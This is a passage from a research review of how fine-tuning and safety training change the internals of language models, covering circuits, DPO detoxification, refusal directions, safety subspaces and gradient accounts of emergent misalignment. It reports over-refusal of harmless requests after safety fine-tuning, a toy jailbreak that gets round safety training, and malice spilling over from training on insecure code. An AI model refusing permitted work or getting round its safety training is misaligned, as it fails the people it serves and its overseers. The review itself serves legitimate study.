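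Another test was to retrain the fine-tuned model on its old task and see how fast it recovered. This took 100 to 1,000 steps with a strongly relevant ability and about 3,000 with a weakly relevant one (the wrapper case). A comparison model that had previously learned only to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a, so recovery in the wrapper case saved only about a third of the steps.

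The team also built a toy version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training. Three opening tokens all meant "count", and in pretraining two of them appeared only with the letter a. The team then fine-tuned the model to count b using the third token. The fine-tuned model failed to count a when the prompt began with the third token, but it still counted a perfectly with either of the other two if pretraining had included enough counting of b.

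For a more realistic check, they trained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a plot twist. The most informative version trained the model on stories without twists even when the instructions asked for one. Afterwards, only 12% of its stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The team then trained both on stories with twists:

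| Training steps on twist stories | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, but the control caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only about 16 stories. The loss on twist stories is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

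### When old abilities do disappear

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities, but their appendix contains exceptions. At the highest learning rate, fine-tuning damaged the compiled counter so badly that further training could not restore its old ability. In another compiled model, which finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, fine-tuning at three of the four learning rates disrupted the sorting step that the program depends on.

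In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long an unused ability lasts. They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that omitted some of its rules (half of the rules in the main experiment). The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own sentences. But when an omitted rule appeared earlier in a sentence, the models still treated it as equivalent to the rules with the same meaning and predicted the next token almost as well as possible. The models lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

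The time a behaviour took to stop was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time the underlying representation took to disappear was proportional to 1/η². Raising the learning rate tenfold would therefore stop the behaviour ten times sooner but erase the representation a hundred times sooner. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates, which builds up over time. This might explain why high learning rates did so much damage in the compiled models, though Jain and colleagues trained those with a different algorithm. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

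The claim that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place holds best when training is short and the learning rate is low. Much ordinary fine-tuning meets these conditions, but the claim does not hold in general.

### Strengthening and reversing a circuit

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They fine-tuned the model on 6,360 such sentences and measured the gap between its scores for the right name and the wrong one. Each additional point multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.7. The gap was 3.55 before fine-tuning, 6.32 after one pass through the data and 26.83 after 100 passes.

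The gain came from the heads that already copied the right name doing so more strongly, new heads taking on the same jobs, and some backup heads starting to act as regular ones. By the end, the original heads produced nearly all of the full circuit's gap of 26.65, and heads from outside the original circuit contributed only about 0.41. Fine-tuning also strengthened the heads that lower the right name's score.

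Fine-tuning on general data sometimes strengthened the circuit as well. The gap was 5.39 in a version of GPT-2 tuned to follow instructions and 4.5 in one tuned on mathematics papers. It was 3.46 in a version tuned on Wikipedia text, about the same as in the original model.

Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the gap went from 3.55 to −11.06. The heads that had copied or suppressed the right name now did the same to the wrong one. The team found no new mechanism for giving wrong answers. A few passes through correct data restored the original circuit and left it stronger than before.

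This is direct evidence that bad data can act by reversing existing components. A second task, predicting a plausible end year for a war, gave similar results. But the tests for both tasks used the same kind of sentence as the training data, so they don't show whether other behaviour that relies on these heads also changed.

### Tasks the model does badly

GPT-2 already gets about 98% of the name sentences right, so fine-tuning doesn't need to build a new circuit for them. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that testing on tasks like this had biased earlier research towards finding reuse. They chose mathematical tasks that their main model, Pythia-1.4B, did badly on. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number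 sequences.

Wang and colleagues found circuits by using gradients to estimate how much each connection between components matters, and keeping the top 5% of connections. Most of the components in a circuit stayed the same during fine-tuning, but the connections changed two to three times as fast as the components. The connections changed mostly in the middle layers and hardly at all in the early layers. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave the same pattern, as did two larger models. They concluded that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by changing how existing components connect.

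However, their method tends to make components look more stable than connections. A component stays in the circuit if any of its connections meets the fixed cutoff, so all its other connections can change without affecting the count of components. A small change in a connection's score can also move it across the cutoff, into or out of the circuit.

Circuits can also vary when the model stays the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same gradient-based method on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and measures how consistently a task's circuit uses the same components across examples. By a strict measure, reuse was only 7–19% for addition and 19–26% for the name task during most of pretraining. A comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning therefore needs a baseline for how much they vary without it. Wang and colleagues found that their circuits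 were more stable under changes to the data than those in an untrained model. This helps, but it doesn't show how much of the measured change is noise.

The choice of task still matters a great deal, as the studies show when set side by side:

| Study | Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | What happened to the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues | GPT-2 small | about 98% | Old heads grew stronger and a few new ones joined |
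| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B | 66% | The method stayed the same, but arithmetic training brought in many more heads |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 16–40% on the main tasks | Most components stayed, but many connections changed |

If a model already has a good circuit for a task, the easiest way for training to improve its answers is to strengthen that circuit. If it doesn't, training has to combine the model's parts in new ways. The toy-model results are consistent with this, since the models that had practised counting b in pretraining learned to count it properly and the others did not.

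But task choice probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old heads could still do the task, while Wang and colleagues tested whether the same connections were still important. Both results could be true of one model. A better test would use a single method on tasks of increasing difficulty. The addition tasks would be a good start, since Pythia-1.4B's initial accuracy is 47% with numbers up to 100 and 10% with numbers up to 500.

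Fine-tuning can also keep most of an existing circuit while adding new content to it. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines how Foundation-Sec, a model fine-tuned for cybersecurity, decides whether to block commands in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows. Foundation-Sec shares most of its circuit for this task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant with the same architecture. But different attention heads dominate in the later part of the circuit, and Foundation-Sec has learned new associations between particular PowerShell terms and the decision to block.

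### From single skills towards a general tendency

Counting letters and choosing names are very different from traits such as malice or flattery. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied something closer to those traits, which is why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". It tested four kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, blocking the hint's effect on eight attention heads restored 69% to 92% of the answers that the hints had changed. Doing the same for random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%.

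Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text. In chat format, they rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning a base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, brought out the tendency in chat. The model then followed hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples, and largely through the same eight attention heads. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect.

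The change seems to lie mostly outside those heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into a fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model still followed hints about as often as before. They also produced the behaviour without training, by adding a single vector to the base model's activations at one layer. The base model then gave the suggested wrong answer on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. More than a third of these items used questions that were also used to compute the vector, so the test was not fully independent.

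In plain text, fine-tuning made four of the six models compared significantly less likely to follow hints, so it does not always make models more compliant. The circuit also played only a modest role in flattery when the models wrote free-form answers, which means it can't be used as a proxy for a general trait.

The remaining studies cover single skills with clear right answers or simple rules, in models with at most about 8 billion weights. They give good reason to expect that fine-tuning uses existing components when those suit the task. But apart from the work on hints, they did not measure anything resembling character or values, and none tested whether training on one subject made a model more hostile or deceptive on others. Studies of toxicity and refusal come closer to this.

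## What does safety training change inside a model?

Developers intend safety training to have broader effects than training in a skill such as counting letters. A model trained to avoid abusive language should avoid it on every topic, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests should recognise them in any wording. Research from 2024 found that this kind of training barely changes the weights and leaves the unwanted abilities in place. Later studies also found that the change is small and widely spread, but they explain its effect differently. They also cast doubt on the idea that safety is stored in a separate part of the weights.

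### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference training makes GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, less abusive. They concentrated on the MLP layers. Given a residual-stream vector x, each of these layers computes

MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + f(k₄₀₉₆ · x) v₄₀₉₆

Each of the layer's 4,096 neurons has a key vector k and a value vector v. The dot product k · x measures how well the input x matches the key, and the function f turns that number into the neuron's activation. The layer then adds v to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. The key and value resemble the read and write vectors of a rank-one update, except that f brings most of the negative dot products close to zero. Multiplying a value vector by the model's token embeddings shows which words it makes more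 likely.

To find value vectors that promote toxic language, the team trained a linear classifier, or probe, on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe's input was the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a vector in the residual stream, so the team could search the model's 98,304 value vectors for those pointing in nearly the same direction. They kept the closest 128. Some of these promote swear words, and one promotes words like "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

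The team then had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text, and subtracted one vector at a time from its last-layer activations. An automated rating tool gave the unmodified model a toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting a toxic value vector lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector lowered it to 0.245. The probe's vector therefore works as a trait direction, and GPT-2 had it before any safety training.

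### A small offset from many neurons

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Let r₊ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred continuation of a prompt has become since training began, and r₋ the same for the rejected one. DPO minimises

−log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Once r₊ is well above r₋, the loss is close to zero and there is little pressure to change the weights further.

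The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. For each one, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the team produced the rejected one by using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. Training on about 6,000 pairs lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

DPO barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. But the toxic neurons had lower activations, because training had added an offset to the residual stream that moved their input away from the toxic keys. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

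The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers. The value vectors in those layers mostly moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero, which flips the sign of their contribution. For example, if a value vector moves by −0.01 along some direction and its neuron has an activation of −0.1, the neuron's contribution along that direction changes by +0.001. A thousand such neurons would together produce a shift of 1.

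Lee and colleagues contrast these spread-out changes with the wrappers in the letter-counting models, where the change was concentrated in a few places. They suspect that preference training spreads its changes because it penalises moving far from the original model's predictions. Their result may also be tidier than usual because they used the same probe to identify the toxic neurons and to generate the rejected examples, so the training data were built around the probe's direction.

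### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, quieting the same neurons in the original model should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in GPT-2 medium and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to its toxicity probe. They set these neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and left the rest of the original model unchanged. The scores below come from a different rating tool, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

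| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral and only 2.5% to 3% in the other two models. Yang and colleagues therefore call the earlier explanation incomplete.

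Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly shifts activations across all MLP neurons. As a result, between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, write less along the toxicity direction and the rest write more, with a net reduction. The neurons that reduce toxicity are those whose value vectors point towards it and have become less active, and those whose value vectors point away from it and have become more active. They divide each kind by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training, which gives the four groups in the table. The 2024 explanation covered only neurons with positive activations whose value vectors point towards toxicity, which make up 7% of the neurons that reduce toxicity in GPT-2 medium.

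Changing all four groups of neurons reproduces most or all of DPO's effect, and in two models it works better than DPO. This is partly expected, because the groups include every neuron that moved in the helpful direction and exclude every neuron that moved the other way. It is more informative that changing a small, carefully chosen set of neurons has little effect.

Both studies found that DPO hardly changes the value vectors, and they disagree mainly about why toxicity falls. The later evidence suggests that in most models the bypass accounts for a minor part of the drop, and the larger part comes from neurons throughout the network pushing against the toxicity direction. Training with ordinary Wikipedia sentences as prompts also reduced toxicity on prompts that provoke abuse. So in this case, fine-tuning acted along a direction the model already had, and the effect extended to inputs unlike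 the training prompts, although it concerned the same trait that the data targeted.

The spread-out pattern seems to depend on the training method. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that DPO makes weak changes across many tokens and layers. Its own method, which is designed to erase the toxic representations, made larger changes that were mostly confined to the toxic tokens and the deeper layers.

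### High similarity can hide real changes

A cosine close to 1 is easy to over-interpret. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by about a fifth of their length. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples from a safety dataset and found that its activations at layer 22 of 26 had an average cosine of 0.98 with the original ones. Chopra then passed both sets through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The similarity measured on these features was only 0.707.

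Part of that drop may come from the autoencoder itself. Its features switch on only above a threshold, so a slight shift can turn one on or off, and its dictionary was fitted to the original model. Fine-tuning on mathematics gave almost the same feature similarity, 0.708, so the drop is weak evidence of an effect specific to safety training.

Chopra also concludes that safety training disrupts early layers more than late ones, unlike training on other tasks. The evidence for this is weak. It rests on counts of disrupted features, 30 in an early layer and 10 in a late one. The method lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. By the similarity measure, safety training changed the late layer more, as training on the other tasks did.

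### A change that responds to unsafe requests

A model that refuses dangerous requests has to treat some inputs differently from others. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024) studied how models learn to do this, using artificial tasks as in the letter-counting experiments. It started from the observation that neither a task nor its subject is usually unsafe alone. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not.

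In their artificial version, some tokens stood for tasks, each a fixed rule for replacing symbols with other symbols. Other tokens, generated by a formal grammar, stood for the subjects. The team marked some combinations of task and subject as unsafe. They first trained small transformers to carry out every instruction, then to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token that stood for a refusal.

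"What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning? A Mechanistic Study" compared three methods of safety training: supervised training, which showed the model the preferred answer; unlearning, which also made the unwanted answer less likely; and direct preference optimization (DPO). All three caused the activations for safe and unsafe inputs to form separate clusters, and the clusters were further apart with DPO and unlearning than with supervised training.

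The team explains this using the idea of a null space. Take the matrix W with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 0). W ignores x₁, so it sends every input of the form (x₁, 0) to zero. These inputs make up the null space of W. The second output is always zero, so W never uses the output directions (0, y). These directions make up the null space of the transpose Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped.

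Suppose x₁ is near zero for safe requests and large for unsafe ones. Training adds an update ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which copies x₁ into the unused output. A safe input (0, 5) still gives (5, 0), but an unsafe input (3, 5), which used to give (5, 0) as well, now gives (5, 3). Later layers can use the second entry to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

Jain and colleagues found approximately this pattern in the first matrix of the MLP layers near the end of the network. The updates were small, wrote mostly into output directions that the old matrix didn't use, and had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. The paper describes unsafe inputs as moving into the null space, which here is the null space of the transpose.

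The output half of this finding needs a baseline, because even a random update would write mostly into unused output directions. The first matrix of an MLP layer typically has about four times as many outputs as inputs, so at least three-quarters of its output directions are unused regardless of what it has learned. For a useful comparison, the team fine-tuned a model further on ordinary instructions, and that update wrote much less into the unused directions.

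The team also tested the update's causal effect by scaling it. Adding a fraction of ΔW to the old weights produced part of the separation between safe and unsafe inputs. Adding more than the full update made a model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks in these toy models had activations similar to those of safe inputs, so the update had little effect on them.

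Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed similar clusters, although the chat versions had also been through other fine-tuning. The toy setup probably made the change simpler than it would be in practice. After safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the spread among unsafe activations, compared with 12% for safe ones. But every unsafe input had the same one-token answer, so there was little reason for their activations to differ.

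This differs from a general push against toxicity, which will affect every topic because it applies to all inputs. An update that responds only to certain inputs can leave the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged. Lee and colleagues measured their offset on provocative prompts, so it is unclear how much it also appears on harmless ones.

### Refusal as a direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends largely on one direction in its activations. This is consistent with the single dominant direction in the toy models, and it made refusal one of the best-known examples of a behaviour controlled by a simple internal mechanism.

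More recently, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts. The sets included several kinds of harmful request, questions that lack necessary information, and requests for things a language model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Adding any of them to the activations still made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

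A cosine of 0.5 is well below the 1 of identical directions, but far above the near-zero value expected for two random vectors in thousands of dimensions. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. The directions' common effect on behaviour is better evidence than the cosine that they share a component. The sparse autoencoder features also included a core shared across kinds of refusal, as well as features specific to particular kinds.

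Whether safety training creates the refusal direction or finds it already in the model is a separate question. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. The places where the models stored facts hardly changed. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was also very similar before and after, and worked in both models. The refusal direction was different. The fine-tuned model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had only a limited effect in the fine-tuned model.

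This suggests that the base model's later layers can already turn the right signal into a refusal, and that fine-tuning changes how the model produces that signal. Reuse therefore describes fine-tuning's effect on truthfulness better than its effect on refusal, even within the same models. Because the fine-tuned versions had received general instruction training, the study can't show which part of the training was responsible.

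### Does safety have its own directions in the weights?

The null-space result and the refusal direction encouraged the idea that safety is a separable component. If it were, developers could fine-tune a model on new material while keeping the update out of the directions that matter for safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

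One study obtained candidate safety directions by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and taking the strongest directions of the difference. It repeated the procedure with base models fine-tuned only on safe responses. It compared these directions with the updates from later fine-tuning on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the candidate directions.

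The directions affected the model's behavior in general, not just its safety. In one test, the team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on data that were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then kept only part of the update. The harmfulness score runs from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Half of the directions, chosen at random | 52% | 1.68 |
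| Half of the directions, the strongest from alignment | 55% | 1.80 |
| All of it | 60% | 2.16 |

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest alignment directions brought out slightly more mathematical skill and slightly more harm than random directions did, a tendency they saw across their models. They interpret these as directions in which any update has a large effect on behaviour. Removing these directions reduced harm, but it also reduced usefulness by a comparable amount.

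The team also measured how much the updates' main subspaces overlap. The harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most. In the models tuned only for safety, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. Using DPO for the safety tuning gave the same results. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have had the largest overlap, since they change safety in opposite ways.

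A similar test on activations found that harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping subspaces. This is consistent with the evidence for a refusal direction, because the overlap measure averages over many dimensions. Two sets of activations that share 99 of 100 dimensions would have an overlap of 0.99, even if the remaining dimension determined whether the model refuses. The results rule out the large, cleanly separate safety region that these defences need, but a narrow safety signal could still exist within shared mechanisms. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) similarly argues that safety is mixed with unrelated concepts in raw activations but becomes separable in sparse autoencoder features.

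In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that LoRA puts safety into a nearly orthogonal subspace, where it doesn't interfere with other abilities. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA or full fine-tuning, and compared the main read directions of each update with those of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

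However, LoRA's read vectors start out random, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal to any eight fixed directions, the number compared here. This random start may explain much of the low similarity, but it can't explain all of it, since LoRA updates for finance and code had higher similarities. Mou and colleagues also compared the safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with other fine-tuning updates. An update could easily avoid the original matrix's strongest directions and still share directions with later training.

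If safety shares its directions with general learning, fine-tuning on an unrelated subject may disturb it, as in the erosion account of broad misbehaviour. Safety training can also harm general abilities. Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on only 4,000 examples of safe responses to jailbreak prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 54% to 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The team read answers from models trained this way and found that they often refused harmless requests. With LoRA and the same data, the score fell by only one point.

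## Does a low-rank change have to act broadly?

A rank-one update can act broadly or narrowly, depending on its read vector, a. It adds its only write vector, b, in proportion to a · x, the match between a and the input x. The update acts on almost every input if a matches something that nearly all inputs have in common, but does almost nothing to most text if a matches something rare, such as one person's name.

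High rank doesn't determine how broadly a change acts either. Adding a tenth of the identity matrix to a weight matrix is a full-rank change that affects every input x, because it adds a tenth of x to the output. But a sum of a hundred read-write pairs that each match a different rare name has rank 100 and leaves most text unaffected.

Low rank does limit an update in other ways. A rank-one update adds a single vector b, scaled by the dot product of the input with a, so it can't add flattery on one topic and malice on another. It also has no threshold, so it adds nothing only when the dot product is zero, and it subtracts a multiple of b when the dot product is negative. It can therefore be limited to medical questions only if earlier layers already represent "this is medical" in a form that a single dot product can pick out.

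### A worked example

Suppose each input x to a matrix has three parts. All prompts share the first, perhaps because they are all questions to an assistant. Medical prompts also have the second, and prompts on other subjects have the third. The training prompt is medical, with x = (3, 1, 0), and an unrelated prompt has x = (3, 0, 1). For simplicity, the write vector is fixed and training adjusts only the read vector a, which starts at zero. The goal of training is to make the response a · x equal 2 on the training prompt.

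Each step of gradient descent changes the read vector a by a multiple of the training prompt, so a is always a multiple of (3, 1, 0). The dot product of that prompt with itself is 10, so a multiple of 0.2 gives a response of 2, and training ends at a = (0.6, 0.2, 0). The response to the unrelated prompt is then 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so 90% of the learned response carries over to a subject that was not in the data.

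A narrow solution also exists. The table shows the shortest read vector that gives a response of 2 to the training prompt and 0 to the unrelated one. It also repeats both calculations with a shared part of 1 instead of 3.

| Shared part | Solution | Read vector | Length | Response to unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gradient descent | (0.6, 0.2, 0) | 0.63 | 1.8 (90%) |
| 3 | Narrow | (0.32, 1.05, −0.95) | 1.45 | 0 |
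| 1 | Gradient descent | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 (50%) |
| 1 | Narrow | (0.67, 1.33, −0.67) | 1.63 | 0 |

All four read vectors fit their training prompt perfectly, so fit to the training data is no reason to prefer the broad ones. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at the broad solution because it is the shortest vector that fits. The narrow solution has to be 2.3 times as long as the broad one when the shared part is large, but only about 15% longer when it is small.

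The narrow solutions also have a negative number in the third place, where the training prompt has a zero, so training on that prompt alone can't produce them. If the training data also include the unrelated prompt with a target of 0, gradient descent reaches the narrow solution, but slowly. When the shared part is 3, the average response to the two prompts settles 19 times as fast as the difference between them, so for a while the model responds about equally to both. The average settles only 3 times as fast when the shared part is 1.

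The example leaves out much of real training, which involves thousands of prompts, many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and optimisers that don't always find the shortest solution. Training also adjusts the write vector. In LoRA, the read vectors start at random values and the write vectors at zero, so the first step changes only the write vectors, and the early spill depends partly on the random read vectors. The response in the example is a single number, which could represent malice or just medical vocabulary. A 90% spill would make the model malicious on other topics only if b raised malice on those topics too. The sizes 3 and 1 are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how large the shared part is in a real model.

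### Overlap between prompts in real models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that real models behave somewhat like the example. Li and colleagues, who found the most misbehaviour on prompts close to the training data, also changed the format of the data while keeping the content. They turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and insecure code into answers to someone asking for help. The code versions caused less misbehaviour on general questions, with an average drop of 52.5%. In terms of the example, training prompts share more with the test questions when they are in a chat format than when they are in a code format.

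Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured overlap more directly in two 32-billion-weight Qwen models that they fine-tuned with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation before fine-tuning lay along the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. They also measured how well the shifts that fine-tuning caused on the training prompts accounted for the shift on the test prompt. In a middle layer, at the prompt's last token, a curve based on the overlap explained 84% of the variation in the second measure on average, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions.

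In the last layer, however, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%, and averaging over all the tokens of a prompt also gave a weak relationship. The analysis covered only three combinations of model, training data and test set, and all the models came from one family. It measured how similarly the activations moved, not how badly the model behaved.

### The general form

The same reasoning extends from one read vector to all the weights of a model. Let z be a training example, meaning a prompt with its answer, and let z′ be another example that is not in the training data. Training on z for one step moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights and η is the learning rate. As He, Xia and Henderson (2024) wrote in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, the resulting fall in the loss on z′ is approximately

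η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a training step on z also makes the answer in z′ more likely. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on z′, and if it is negative, the answer becomes less likely.

For a single weight matrix and a single token, the gradient is gxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The inner product for two examples then splits into two factors:

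(x · x′)(g · g′)

The first factor measures how similar the inputs are. The second measures whether moving the matrix's output in the same direction helps produce both answers. In the worked example, the second factor is the same for both prompts, so only the inputs matter, and their similarity of 9/10 gives the 90% spill. In a real model, training on bad medical advice makes a malicious answer about politics more likely only if the second factor is also positive. A trait direction that many topics share could make it positive, because moving the output along that direction would help produce both answers.

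The formula also shows that a rank limit doesn't cause the spill to other inputs. Even when every weight can change, the first gradient step on one token is −ηgxᵀ, a rank-one update whose read vector is the token's own activation. Full fine-tuning therefore starts with updates that respond to whatever the training inputs have in common with other inputs, as LoRA updates tend to.

For a model that outputs probabilities, the size of the effect depends on more than the match between the two prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) in which the other two factors are how far the model's prediction on the training prompt is from the target and how the probabilities on the other prompt change when its scores change. Training examples that the model predicts poorly therefore have larger effects on other prompts, other things being equal.

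The argument so far covers only one small step. Over many steps the gradients change, so the inner product from the first step may stop being a good predictor. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyses a simple linear network in which the terms neglected by using only the initial gradients shrink with the square of the model's error. These terms are small in fine-tuning because a pretrained model already makes small errors on the new task. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) reports earlier findings that predictions based only on gradients at the pretrained weights did about as well as actual fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that regularised fine-tuning, which limits how far the model moves, stays in the range where this approximation works.

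Harmful data may be a harder case. A safety-trained model assigns a low probability to bad advice, so its initial errors on such data are probably larger than on an ordinary task.

### Was this measurable before 2025?

By 2024 researchers had the formula, open models whose gradients they could compute, and enough computing power. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) points out that most researchers had the resources to measure how training on one sample affects another. They could have collected some insecure code and some malicious answers to unrelated questions, and compared the gradients of the two in a model not yet trained on either.

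Luxi He and colleagues made a closely related measurement in April 2024. They used gradients to find harmless-looking examples that would weaken a chat model's refusals, and the examples they selected did far more damage than random ones. When they ranked examples only by the inner product of their gradients with those of harmful answers, the lowest-ranked examples did at least as much damage as the highest-ranked ones. The ranking worked once they subtracted each example's match with safe answers to the same requests.

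Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared gradients for related facts. A model edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, for example, should also say that he speaks Arabic. Edits carried over to these implied facts more reliably when the two facts had more similar gradients, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The gradients for "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" were also very similar, and edited models tended to answer "Syria" to both. But for facts that an edit should not have changed, Qin and colleagues found no significant link between gradient similarity and how much the model's answers changed.

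The direct test for insecure code came only in October 2026. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It reported the probability that a random insecure example matches the malicious answers better than a random secure one, so 0.5 means no difference.

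| Model | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

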